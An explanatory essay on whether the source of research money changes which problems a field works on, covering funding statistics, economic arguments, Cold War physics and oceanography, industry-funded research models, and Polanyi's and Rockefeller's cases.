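# Does the source of research money change which problems a field works on?

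## Who pays for research and how payment could change its direction

Research funding pays for scientists' salaries, students, equipment and experiments. Most of it comes from three sources. Governments spend tax money through agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which supports medical research, and through defence ministries. Companies pay for research in their own laboratories and, on a much smaller scale, in universities. Foundations and individual donors give to causes they choose. Universities also spend their own money, some of which is income from past gifts.

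A health ministry, a drug company and a patients' charity want different things from research, so their money might produce different research. A field's research direction is the mix of problems it works on, measured for instance by the share of papers or researchers on each topic. Some people hold that funders set this direction, while others hold that researchers choose their problems and funding follows their choices. A third view is that the conditions attached to the money matter more than who provides it.

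### Who pays now

The United States spent an estimated $993 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The UK spent £79.4 billion that year, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026). Feather and Young (2026) break down the UK total by who paid in *Overall R&D investment increased in cash and real terms in 2024*.

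| Payer | US, all R&D | US, R&D at universities | UK, all R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75% | 5% | 57% |
| Government | 19% | 60% | about 31%, together with overseas payers |
| Universities' own funds | 3% | 26% | 9% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 2% | 6% | 2.4% |

The nonprofit share of all American R&D is for 2023 and comes from the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2025). The British figure for government and overseas payers is what remains after subtracting the other three.

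Business is the largest funder in both national totals, but 99% of American business money pays for work done within the business sector. Much of that work is experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes and makes up two-thirds of all American R&D. The federal government is the largest funder of basic research, which aims to understand something without a particular application in view. It covered 40% of basic research in 2024, and business covered 34%. A university biologist and a software engineer at a large company therefore work under quite different funding systems, and a national average doesn't accurately describe either one.

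Statistics can also give different totals depending on whether they count who pays for research or who carries it out. British companies carried out £55.6 billion of R&D in 2024 but paid for only £45 billion, so others must have paid for at least £10.6 billion of the companies' work.

Philanthropy's share is the hardest to measure. It looks tiny in the national totals, but the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) puts it at $27.0 billion in 2024, or 21% of the money for basic and applied research at American universities and nonprofit institutes. Part of the gap comes from leaving out companies and experimental development, and the rest from how old gifts are counted. Conn (2025) adds current giving by nonprofit funders to an estimate of what university endowments pay out for research, and sets that estimate at a quarter of what universities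 report spending from their own funds. Michele Hujber reports the Alliance's total for 2023 as $24.2 billion, of which $16.8 billion was current giving, so about three-tenths of the total rests on the estimate. The two parts can affect research direction differently, since an active foundation can choose a new topic next year, while a university often decides for itself how to spend endowment income, within any limits the donor set.

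Since the 1960s, American research funding has shifted from the federal government toward business. Federal R&D funding peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964 and had fallen to 0.63% by 2024 (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, 2026). Business funding stayed below 1% of GDP through the 1960s and reached 2.54% in 2024. The federal share of funding for basic research at universities and nonprofit institutes also fell, from 76% in 1965 to 51% in 2023 (Science Philanthropy Alliance, 2025). If funders do influence which problems researchers choose, shifts this large should have had detectable effects.

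### Why economists expect companies to neglect basic research

Basic research made up 6% of American business R&D in 2023, compared with 24% of federal R&D commitments in 2024. Economists have long attributed this sort of gap to the difficulty of charging everyone who uses a general principle that a company discovers. Competitors can read the paper, hire the scientist or build on the product. The company pays for all of the work but captures only part of its value, so it does less basic research than would be best for society.

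Richard Nelson argued along these lines in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. *Funding Scientific Knowledge* (Gans and Murray, 2012) sets out both arguments. Nelson took the fact that companies do any basic research at all as evidence that the public should pay for more. Suppose a company captures a quarter of the value of its basic research. It adds projects until the last dollar it spends brings in one dollar of revenue. That dollar creates four dollars of value for society, and the next would create nearly as much, but the company stops there. If nonprofit laboratories can do the work at no greater cost, as Nelson assumed, public money spent on further projects is well spent.

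In his version of the argument, Arrow predicts that without public funding there will be too little invention, and that what there is will lean towards applied work close to the market.

The spending figures fit that prediction, but less neatly than the contrast between 6% and 24% suggests. Almost half of federal R&D commitments in 2024 went to experimental development, and the Department of Defense made half of all federal commitments. Gans and Murray object to the classic argument's use of a single line from basic to applied research. They use Donald Stokes's scheme, which rates a project separately on how much it adds to understanding and how soon it is useful. Niels Bohr's atomic physics scored high on understanding alone, Thomas Edison's inventions on usefulness alone, and Louis Pasteur's work on both. Public funders support work of all these kinds. The National Science Foundation (NSF)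 mostly backs work like Bohr's, while the Department of Defense paid for the gallium arsenide radio technology that mobile phone networks later used.

Companies have also moved towards basic research. Between 2012 and 2023, their share of American basic research funding rose from 21% to an estimated 35%, while the federal share fell from 52% to 41%, even though federal spending on it grew after adjusting for inflation. Small changes in these figures are weak evidence because firms classify their own spending, and some tightened their definitions in the 2023 survey. The figures are compatible with Nelson and Arrow's view that firms do too little basic research relative to its value, since firms could do a lot of it and still do too little.

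The argument can be used to predict which projects a company will pay for, but not what the scientists would have done with another funder. A company with a large programme in applied chemistry may have hired chemists who already wanted to do applied chemistry.

### How money could reach the choice of problem

Funders can change a field's direction most directly by steering, which means causing researchers to work on problems they would not otherwise have chosen. The obvious tool is a targeted call, which invites proposals on a topic the funder has named. An investigator-initiated grant lets the researcher propose the topic, which leaves more freedom, but perhaps less than it appears to, because applicants try to guess what reviewers like.

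Selection can produce the same list of funded projects without any steering, if the funder supports researchers who already work on the problems it favours. Scientists also select. In Gans and Murray's model, they accept or refuse funding depending on their other options and how much they value the freedom to disclose their results. Selection can still alter a field's output without changing anyone's choice of problem. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers work on one topic, everyone writes one paper a year, and a funder then gives those 20 enough help to write two each. The topic's share of papers rises from 20% to 33%, while its share of researchers stays at 20%.

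Funding can also change a field's direction through entry, as new researchers join and take up the problems for which there is money. A doctoral student has much less to lose than a professor who would be leaving behind twenty years of expertise in one problem, and often goes where there is a paid position. The federal government funds a quarter of American doctoral students in science and engineering and nearly half of postdoctoral researchers, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance. The NIH alone supported nearly 24,000 graduate students in 2024, the vast majority of them in biology and health.

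Funders differ in how many newcomers they bring into a field. NIH and NSF ask applicants to explain how they will train students and postdocs, whereas other funders usually make fewer such demands. *Money for Something* (Funk, Glennon and colleagues, 2019) tracked research groups at 26 American institutions through monthly payroll records and found that groups tended to employ fewer graduate students and postdocs when their non-federal spending rose. A shift from public to private money could therefore slow entry into a field even if established researchers kept the same interests.

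In-kind support is help given as computing time, data, access to a model or staff time rather than as a grant. It makes some problems much cheaper to study than others. Public facilities have a similar effect. NSF paid for national observatories and a South Pole station in the 1950s, and an astronomer with telescope time can study questions that an equally gifted colleague without it cannot. The giver can influence which topics are studied without expressing any opinion about them, as long as the resource suits some questions better than others.

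Funders can also influence a field's direction by controlling access to results, which mostly affects what other researchers can work on later. When the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome in competition with the publicly funded Human Genome Project, some observers called for an end to the public funding, arguing that it now duplicated private work. The public funders replied that their project would release its data quickly and in full, while Celera kept tight control of its own. Both projects had chosen the same problem, but their different data policies affected which follow-up problems outside researchers could take on.

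### A field of 100 researchers

An invented example shows how these routes combine. A field has 100 researchers, 20 of whom work on topic A. A funder announces a large programme on A. Four established researchers switch to it from other topics, and 20 newcomers join the field, all to work on A. The topic's share of researchers rises from 20% to about 37% (44 of 120).

That is a big change in research direction, even though 76 of the 80 established researchers outside topic A stayed where they were. Switching alone would have brought topic A's share of researchers to 24%, while new researchers entering the field would alone have brought it to 33%. Someone who interviewed the established researchers would conclude that money barely affects what scientists do, while someone who counted researchers by topic would conclude that the effect is enormous, and both would have their facts right.

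How much credit the funder deserves depends on what the 20 newcomers would have done without the programme, which can't be determined from the head count. They might never have joined the field, in which case some other field or industry lost 20 people. Or they might have joined anyway and divided among the topics as the established researchers had, with four on A and 16 elsewhere. Topic A would then have stayed at 20% without the programme, so the money redirected 16 newcomers as well as four established researchers.

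### Telling steering from selection

The simplest way to study a funder's influence is to sort papers by who paid for the research and compare their topics, but this can't show whether the funder steered researchers toward those topics or selected researchers who already worked on them. If a foundation's ten grant holders all publish on topic A, they may have been working on A for years before the foundation found them, or they may have dropped other work to take its money.

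National figures are ambiguous in the same way. The life sciences account for 57% of R&D spending at American universities, and the health department is the largest federal funder of university research. Its budget may have drawn universities into biology. But Congress may also fund health research generously because biologists have promising ideas and voters want cures, in which case the science at least partly determines the funding.

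Several studies had found that academics with company sponsors publish more. Funk and colleagues think this is more likely because companies pick productive researchers than because sponsorship makes researchers productive. They followed the same research groups as their mix of funding changed, so that lasting differences between groups would matter less. Groups with some non-federal money were more likely to patent and less likely to publish than groups funded entirely by federal money. Among groups that started with more non-federal money, a further increase was associated with an even lower likelihood of publishing. This is better evidence than a single snapshot, but it doesn't show why the funding changed. A group that has already decided to develop a product may look for a company to pay for it. Patents and papers are also only a rough guide to which problems a group works on.

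A natural experiment deals with the first of those difficulties. It is an event outside the researchers' control that changes funding for some of them and not others, such as a lottery among eligible applicants or a sudden cut to one agency's budget. Grant competitions can also provide natural experiments. If money runs out at the hundredth-ranked proposal, the applicants just above and just below that cutoff are probably similar. Suppose all of them proposed work on topic A, and three years later 60% of the narrow winners and 50% of the narrow losers are working on it. The grants then account for about ten of the winners' 60 percentage points. The other 50 points are work that would have gone ahead without the grants, but a simple count of funded papers would credit that work to the funder too.

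Even a clear result of this kind applies only to the people compared. The call may have drawn both winners and losers towards topic A while they were writing their proposals, and comparing the two groups would not show that. It would also leave out people who entered the field after the competition. In the field of 100, a study that tracked only established researchers would include the four who switched but not the 20 who arrived.

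Often no lottery or cut-off is available, so researchers use matched comparisons. They pair each funded scientist with an unfunded one who has a similar career stage, publication record and earlier choice of topics, then check whether the two scientists' topics diverge after the grant. Matching removes differences that appear in the records, but not a private intention to change topic, which may be what led one of them to apply.

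All of these designs need to measure a change of problem. Official subject categories are usually too coarse, but text-similarity measures are finer. In a simple version, a program turns each abstract into a list of numbers, one for each word, with rare words counting for more. Two texts score near 1 if they share most of their distinctive vocabulary and 0 if they share none. A researcher can then check whether a scientist's papers moved closer to the wording of a funder's call after the grant, or had been just as close for years before it. The scores can mislead because scientists know how to write for funders, and a laboratory can adopt the vocabulary of a call in its abstracts while carrying on with much the same experiments.

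## The view that whoever pays sets the agenda

People who hold this view claim that if someone else had paid, the field would have worked on different problems. Their best-known historical case is American physics after the Second World War, when nearly all the money for basic research came from agencies concerned with defence. Physicists saw the connection at the time. Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that for fifteen years "a high proportion of the working hours of US physicists" had been related to national security.

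### Military money and American physics

The historian Paul Forman made the case for this view in a 1987 article. David Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, went through the article's figures in a lecture. American funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1949, 96% of it came from defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which was civilian in name but ran the nuclear weapons complex. By 1954 the defence share had risen to 98%, even though the National Science Foundation, a fully civilian agency, had opened in 1950.

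Forman argued that military money turned physicists towards devices and techniques and away from fundamental questions, though many of them believed they were still choosing their own problems. His main example was quantum electronics, the field behind the maser and the laser, which use the energy levels of atoms and molecules to amplify microwaves and light. Military offices funded the field and also helped organise it. In 1958 the Office of Naval Research asked the physicist Charles Townes to organise a conference on the technological uses of quantum resonances. He and his committee named it "Quantum Electronics–Resonance Phenomena", which placed the subject on the border between physics and engineering. Forman called the effects of military funding "distorting", and historians still "trade barbs" over the word, according to an essay in the online magazine Berfrois.

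Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990) that there was no undistorted physics from which defence money could have diverted the field. Calling a field distorted requires some idea of the shape it should have had. Kevles also found that physics flourished under defence funding. Particle physics grew along with the branches that had direct military uses, such as microelectronics, and the field as a whole became more diverse.

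This reply works better against the word "distorted" than against the claim about cause. We can ask what the same physicists would have studied with the same money from a civilian agency without assuming anything about what physics ought to be. Growth across the whole field doesn't settle that question, because if work on devices grew thirtyfold and fundamental work fifteenfold, both would flourish but the mix would still shift towards devices. Forman's figures don't settle it either, since they record who paid, and when one group of funders provides 98% of the money, there is hardly any physics with other funding to compare.

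The war also changed much more than funding. Peter Galison writes in *Physics between War and Peace* that its effects on physics were "too great, and too varied" for any one essay to cover. Physicists learned new skills in microwave engineering on wartime radar projects, and some would probably have moved towards work on devices regardless of who paid.

In *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), Joan Lisa Bromberg used the papers of individual researchers in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields the distortion argument relies on most. She found that physicists who worked on military devices were pursuing fundamental questions at the same time. This is evidence against a simple version of Forman's argument, in which device work crowds out everything else. It does not show how much time each kind of work took, or whether the next generation had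 the same interests.

Military money may have changed the direction of physics more through new physicists than through established ones. After 1945 the number of new physics doctorates grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined, according to Kaiser, while the share of Americans in the usual age range for graduate school was falling. If the change came mainly through these newcomers, the papers of established physicists would show little sign of it.

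### What the Navy wanted to know about the ocean

Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021), a history of American oceanography in the Cold War, covers what the field neglected as well as what it learned. The US Navy paid for much of the research at the leading institutions, including Scripps in California and Woods Hole in Massachusetts. To hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, the Navy needed to know how temperature, salinity and pressure bend the path of sound through seawater, and what the sea floor looked like.

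Oceanographers learned a great deal in the process about deep currents and the shape and magnetism of the sea floor, some of which later became evidence for plate tectonics. The Navy also paid for *Alvin*, a small research submarine. In 1977 *Alvin* carried scientists to hot springs on the sea floor near the Galápagos, where they found communities of animals that nobody had known about.

Oreskes argues that the Navy's interests led oceanographers to treat the sea far more as a medium for sound and submarines than as a place where things live. This gap in their knowledge became embarrassing in the 1990s, when physical oceanographers planned to measure ocean warming by sending loud, low-frequency sound across the Pacific. Opponents asked what the noise would do to whales, and the planners had little to tell them. Oreskes also thinks the Navy held back geologists who were trying to work out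 whether continents move, because it classified detailed maps of the sea floor.

Neglected research is harder to document than discoveries. A historian who blames the Navy for weak marine biology has to show that people wanted to do the work and lacked only funding. The classified maps are firmer evidence of the Navy's influence, because the data existed and identifiable scientists couldn't see them. *Alvin* is evidence against the view, since the Navy paid for the vessel and scientists used it to discover something the Navy had not been looking for.

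A funder that chooses the questions can't guarantee the answers. *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (Heyck and Kaiser, 2010) reviews later histories of research that military money made possible but whose results surprised or annoyed the funders. Researchers on one military-funded project interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Mathematicians developed game theory to study war, and peace researchers and evolutionary biologists later used it.

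### Paying for sound research on another cause

A company whose product harms people cares more about what research finds than a navy does, but it can achieve much of what it wants by influencing which questions researchers study. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how companies fund or publicise accurate research on other causes of the harm. Freeborn told Northeastern Global News that misleading work of this kind can come from "good scientists following all the principles" of their trade.

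In an early example, tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, air pollution, coal smoke and even early marriage as causes of lung disease. Their joint research committee publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who often appeared as an expert witness and blamed asbestos for patients' lung disease. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so much of this research was worth doing. Coca-Cola later funded the Global Energy Balance Network, a research group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight.

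O'Connor and Freeborn use a small probability model to show how accurate research can lower a reasonable person's confidence that a product is to blame for a harm. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks are driving up obesity and, independently, a 40% chance that inactivity is. Obesity has a 10% chance of rising if neither cause is at work, 80% if one is and 90% if both are. These beliefs can be represented by 1,000 possible worlds.

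| Causes at work | Worlds | Worlds where obesity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks and inactivity | 240 | 216 |
| Drinks only | 360 | 288 |
| Inactivity only | 160 | 128 |
| Neither | 240 | 24 |

Obesity has risen, which leaves 656 worlds. Drinks are a cause in 504 of them, so confidence that drinks are a cause goes up to 77%. Then a good study shows that inactivity is definitely a cause. That leaves only the 344 worlds in the first and third rows. Drinks are a cause in 216 of those, so confidence falls to 63%. The person is right to lower their confidence, because inactivity explains some of what drinks seemed to explain.

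Confidence falls, but only to slightly above the 60% where it began. It would barely change in someone who was already nearly certain about drinks from studies that examined them directly, so distraction should work best while there is still little evidence against the product. In reply to the objection that accurate information can't hurt, O'Connor and Freeborn point out that the information is selected, so the public hears a lot about one cause and too little about the other.

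Whoever pays could set the agenda without any scientist changing topic. In the mid-twentieth century the American sugar industry paid for research on dietary fat and heart disease. In a 2018 defence of the scientists involved, which O'Connor and Freeborn discuss, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer point out that these were mainstream researchers doing high-quality work, and find little evidence that the money affected it. Meanwhile the British Egg Marketing Board and the National Dairy Council, whose products contain fat, were paying for research on sugar and heart disease. Each industry found people who already suspected the other's product, so it was selecting researchers rather than steering them. With both sides paying, it is not obvious which way the field as a whole would have moved.

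### How a sponsor can shift a field by choosing whom to fund

Company-sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor's product more often than independent trials do, but by the usual checks their methods are at least as good. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) conclude that fraud can't be the main explanation. They examine another explanation, which Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner proposed in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017).

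Holman and Bruner began with drugs for irregular heartbeat. Some researchers thought suppressing irregular beats would prevent heart attacks, and others doubted it. Drug companies could prefer the first group without anyone behaving badly. Thousands of patients had died by the time evidence of the drugs' dangers emerged.

Their model has 20 researchers and two treatments. Treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 45%, but the researchers don't know this. In each round they test whichever treatment looks better to them, then update their beliefs using their own and their colleagues' results. Because methods vary, the model draws each researcher's success rate with a treatment from a bell curve centred on the true rate. A wider curve means more varied methods. Newcomers replace researchers who leave the field.

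Holman and Bruner then add to their model a company that profits from B. The company funds researchers whose methods make B look better than it is by more than a set threshold, and the money raises their output. It never asks anyone to change a method or a result. Holman and Bruner found that even a small increase in output could lead the community away from the better treatment, and that this became easier as methods became more varied.

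In a simpler invented case, everyone knows that treatment A works for 50% of patients, and ten laboratories are testing treatment B, which actually works for 45%. Each laboratory tests 100 patients a year until the company pays the two with the most favourable results to test 1,000 each.

| Laboratories | Success rate they find for B | Patients without the company | Patients with the company |
|---|---|---|---|
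| 2 | 35% | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 45% | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 55% | 200 | 2,000 |
| All 10 | | 1,000, of whom 45% recover | 2,800, of whom 51% recover |

Anyone who adds up the results now prefers B, the worse treatment, even though all ten laboratories have reported honestly and would have used the same methods without the money. The company needed to raise the two laboratories' output more than sixfold, because an increase of exactly sixfold would bring the pooled rate to 50%, a tie between the treatments.

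Public money can make this worse. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, an independent agency that rewarded productive researchers ended up funding the same ones the company had, because the company's money had made them productive. If such an agency doubled the output of the two largest laboratories in the example, the pooled rate for B would rise to 53%. Newcomers can also make the effect last. Suppose two of the middle laboratories close and are replaced by new ones, run by people who trained in the sponsored laboratories and use the same methods. Even if the company then stops funding research and every laboratory goes back to 100 patients, the pooled rate is 47% instead of 45%.

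### What the model has to assume

The company needs to choose among laboratories that get different results. If all ten found a rate of 45%, funding some of them could not make B look better than A. The company also needs the freedom to choose whom it pays, and a field where laboratories that produce more have more influence. Readers must also take the results at face value. In the invented case, someone who sorted the trials by method would see that the two sponsored laboratories always found 55% and the others never did, and would ask about the methods instead of counting patients.

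Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object to a different assumption, that the company knows in advance how each researcher's studies will tend to come out, because researchers don't know that about themselves. In their version of the model, which has 100 scientists, the company starts without this knowledge, sees what the scientists it funds find, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results suit it. Over 400 rounds, the company still disrupted agreement on the true hypothesis, and where methods varied a lot it could move the consensus to the false one. But it had to experiment by making half of its funding choices at random, and it failed if it settled early on scientists who looked promising.

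They had expected the company to do worse, so the result adds some support. But their version is harsher in another way, because only funded scientists produce evidence. When the company is the only funder, a scientist it drops produces no more evidence, whereas an academic without company money can usually keep publishing something.

They also tested a second funder that picked scientists at random. With both funders active, methods had to vary more before the company could overturn the consensus. Proposed research lotteries usually screen applications for quality first, a step the simulation leaves out. In Holman and Bruner's remedy, the independent agency ignores company-funded work when it judges productivity. That worked in their model, but only because the agency could tell which work the company had funded.

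Readers of technology research often can't tell who funded it. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found more than a thousand people listed on Meta's research blog as recipients of its grants or fellowships, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The first figure counts people and the second counts papers, so the gap doesn't measure how many recipients failed to disclose. They also came across papers that named a company as funder but declared no competing interests.

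### When the payer also owns the data

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that lenient disclosure rules give technology companies "significant discretion in shaping research directions within the academy". They think both selection and distraction occur. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels that discourage users from sharing misinformation, an approach that treats users' behaviour as the problem. Public money does little to offset the companies' influence. US federal grants for research on misinformation totalled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, equal to 0.6% of what Meta spent on research and development in 2024 alone.

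Their best evidence that companies affect the choice of problem concerns access to data rather than grants. Social media companies have given outsiders some information about what users post and share, but very little about what users see or how the recommendation systems work. Researchers may therefore be unable to start studying those systems, even though they have some data for studying sharing.

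In a current project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, Meta gives four laboratories data about teenage users but bars them from requesting the specific content those teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers, who had that information, found that material close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, against 3.3% for other teenagers. However independent the four laboratories are in other respects, they can't check or extend that finding.

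*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* argues from examples that its authors selected. It doesn't estimate how many researchers would study recommendation systems if they had the data, and companies have privacy reasons for some of the limits on data access. Still, the funder's influence on which problems researchers study is easier to trace here than in Cold War physics. Forman had to infer what physicists would have done with other money, whereas a data agreement can explicitly prohibit certain requests.

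## The view that researchers choose and money follows them

People who think researchers stay in control hold that scientists pick problems for scientific reasons, and that funders mostly decide which scientists can afford to go ahead. On this view, a different funder would change who gets grants but not what researchers want to study. Most funders can only offer money, which researchers can turn down, or take and carry on much as before. Meta, by contrast, can rule out a research question by withholding data.

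### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

The classic argument for this view is in Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962). Polanyi asks the reader to imagine several helpers who have to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces in any one share will fit together. If each gets a complete duplicate set, the team does little better than its best member. They do far better working on one puzzle in sight of each other, because every piece one helper fits shows the others what new steps are possible. Polanyi calls this mutual adjustment. He thinks scientists do the same when they read each other's results and choose their next problem accordingly.

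Polanyi argues that central direction of science fails because it limits research to what one person can see, as if a supervisor told every helper where to put each piece of a puzzle. The people working on each part know best what to try next there, and no single scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of the whole. But scientists can judge work in the specialties next to their own, and these overlapping judgments combine into a shared opinion across all of science about which work has merit.

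Polanyi also thinks planners can't choose research by its usefulness, because nobody can foresee the uses. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel programme what technical applications Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. It's an odd example, since the American government had built the bomb by directing thousands of scientists towards a single goal. Polanyi allows for emergencies in which scientists willingly do such work, and he leaves industrial and government laboratories out of his argument, so the argument covers mainly university science.

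He says it doesn't matter whether grants come from public or private sources, as long as they go to the scientists and subjects that scientific opinion considers most promising. A navy that pays for ocean acoustics because it needs to find submarines doesn't meet that condition. But the condition does provide a standard for undistorted science, which Kevles found missing from Forman's case against military funding. By this standard, a field is undistorted if its money follows its own scientists' judgment of merit.

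Polanyi accepts that outsiders can damage science. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he writes, and mentions that the Soviet Union stopped research in genetics for 25 years. But a funder that can stop some lines of work can change which problems a field works on, even if it can't produce the discoveries it wants.

Polanyi's best evidence is an episode he took part in. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on government money for British universities, asked the Royal Society to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi objected that universities should appoint the most eminent candidate they could attract, whatever the specialty. Manchester had done that with its chair of physics, which went in turn to specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. The Society's committees drew up their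 lists anyway, and a year later it sent universities a circular recommending seven new schools of research. As far as Polanyi could tell, almost nothing happened; the chemistry committee had wanted a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to him.

Central advice had little effect here. But Polanyi doesn't mention any money attached to the recommendations, so the episode is poor evidence of what would have happened if the government had offered to pay for seven new professors.

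### What scientists give up for the freedom to publish

If scientists value their independence, they should accept lower pay to keep it. This is hard to see in ordinary salary data, because the scientists most in demand can get both independence and high pay. Suppose a star biologist can earn $100,000 in a job that lets her publish or $110,000 in one that doesn't, while a less sought-after colleague can earn $80,000 or $88,000. She takes the job that allows publishing and he takes the one that doesn't. Comparing their salaries would suggest that the freedom to publish comes with an extra $12,000, although each of them would earn less by choosing it.

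In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral position and looking for a long-term job. His main sample was 66 people with a total of 164 offers. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue existing research projects. Jobs with more scientific freedom seemed to pay more when he compared different people, but they paid less when he compared each person's own offers, even after he left out academic jobs.

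The sample is small, but Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides on the study, reports that the offers people accepted were comparable to the ones they rejected, and that biologists with several offers looked similar to those with only one. Williams also points out another possible explanation besides a taste for science. Publications help a scientist get the next job, so some of these biologists may have been giving up pay now to earn more later.

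Stern's result supports the idea that scientists resist giving up control, although he mostly measured freedom to publish. Only the question about continuing existing projects deals directly with the choice of problem. And if scientists put a dollar value on their independence, a funder can offer them more than that. For example, a biologist who would give up $10,000 a year to keep her project might drop it for $15,000.

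That price varies a lot between people. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing for nothing, while more able and better-trained scientists tended to want more money to give it up. A company that restricts publishing can therefore save money by hiring the people who mind least. This would be selection, with the scientists who care most about their independence working elsewhere.

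### Relabelling and real changes of topic

University scientists who need grants can also keep their independence by describing the work they already do in the funder's language. In *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023), the sociologist of science Grit Laudel sorts scientists' responses to funding into four kinds. They try to change the funding environment, find ways to win resources, use the resources they have differently, or adapt the content of their research. Relabelling a project is a way to win resources. Laudel argues that all four affect the research in the end, but only the last is by definition a change of content.

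Scientists certainly relabel projects to get funding. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, a review of research on how policy affects the content of science, conclude that "window dressing" plays an important role in grant applications. But they also conclude that funders' priorities have real effects. In the interview studies they review, researchers moved towards mainstream, applied and low-risk topics, partly because they expected reviewers to prefer them. These studies mostly rely on what scientists say about their own behaviour, which could bias the findings in either direction, because scientists may not want to admit that they changed topics to get money or that they misdescribed a project to get it.

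Grants can also keep scientists on their old topics. Reviewers favour proposals that build on the applicant's earlier work, so researchers who want to start something new often have to "bootleg" money from an existing grant. A physicist who does this is choosing her own problem, as Polanyi would expect, but she can do so only if she already has a grant and works around the funder.

Laudel's interviews raise doubts about Polanyi's condition that money should follow merit. For *The quality myth* (2006), she talked to 45 German and 21 Australian experimental physicists about how they got funding. A good proposal and a good reputation were important, but so were factors that were unrelated to quality and that the physicists couldn't control. They adapted to improve their chances, with limited success.

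The 2016 review's clearest contrast between relabelling and real change comes from Leydesdorff and Gauthier (1996), who compared how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national programmes in priority fields. In the Netherlands, the specialties that the government favoured grew faster than the national average. The Canadians seem to have treated the programmes as one more source of money for work they were already doing. Leydesdorff and Gauthier attribute the difference partly to the better integrated Dutch research system and partly to its spare money. Dutch scientists had enough general funding to add new research, while the Canadians needed the programme money to continue their existing projects.

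In this comparison of two countries, the scientists with more secure funding followed the government's priorities more closely, which is the reverse of what one might expect. Other differences between the two countries could also explain the result. The Dutch system later lost its spare money, and a 2014 study by Laudel and Weyer found that national priorities could then make fields outside them disappear. Scientists can relabel their work only if it is close enough to a priority for the new label to be believable.

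*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares Danish biomedical scientists in privately funded centres with those in an ordinary department of the same public university. As money became concentrated on specialties that interested private funders, researchers also described considerable pressure to adapt their work.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Before the Second World War, large private foundations were the most important patrons of academic science in the United States. Government and industry spent more on research, but they mostly did that research themselves. In *The Management of Science* (1976), the historian Robert Kohler describes how the Rockefeller Foundation moved from a hands-off policy to a much more active one.

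In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities gave universities money for buildings and endowments and let them decide how to use it. One of the charities, the International Education Board, granted $16 million for the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, and only 1.6% of it went directly to research. The Rockefeller Foundation's trustees feared being accused of "dictating the course of scientific research". But universities were growing quickly, and by the mid-1920s the Foundation could no longer influence science as a whole very much through gifts of this kind, so it had to concentrate on fewer things.

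In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist from the University of Wisconsin, in charge of its natural sciences division. Weaver wanted to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. His grants helped biologists use isotopes to trace chemical reactions, ultracentrifuges to separate large molecules, and X-ray crystallography to work out molecular structures. In 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology".

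Some later accounts give the Foundation most of the credit for the field. The Rockefeller Archive Center calls the programme "top-down science", and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* describes the Foundation as "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science".

Kohler's article provides good evidence for this reading. Weaver chose projects according to a plan, worked out specific research schemes and looked for scientists to carry them out. From 1933, a project had to fit the programme as well as be interesting to get money from his division. The choice of programme depended heavily on who was in charge. Weaver's predecessor, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, had wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned in 1931 after about a year. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee who reviewed the Foundation's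 work in 1934, had no doubt about its influence. He wrote that if a foundation announced an interest in a subject, "there will be plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for studying it.

But Weaver's idea wasn't new. Geneticists around T. H. Morgan already expected the next big advance to be a chemical understanding of the gene. Biochemists were isolating hormones, and physicists such as Niels Bohr and Max Delbrück were predicting a revolution in biology. Weaver chose among ambitions that scientists already had, and he relied on them to turn his plan into experiments.

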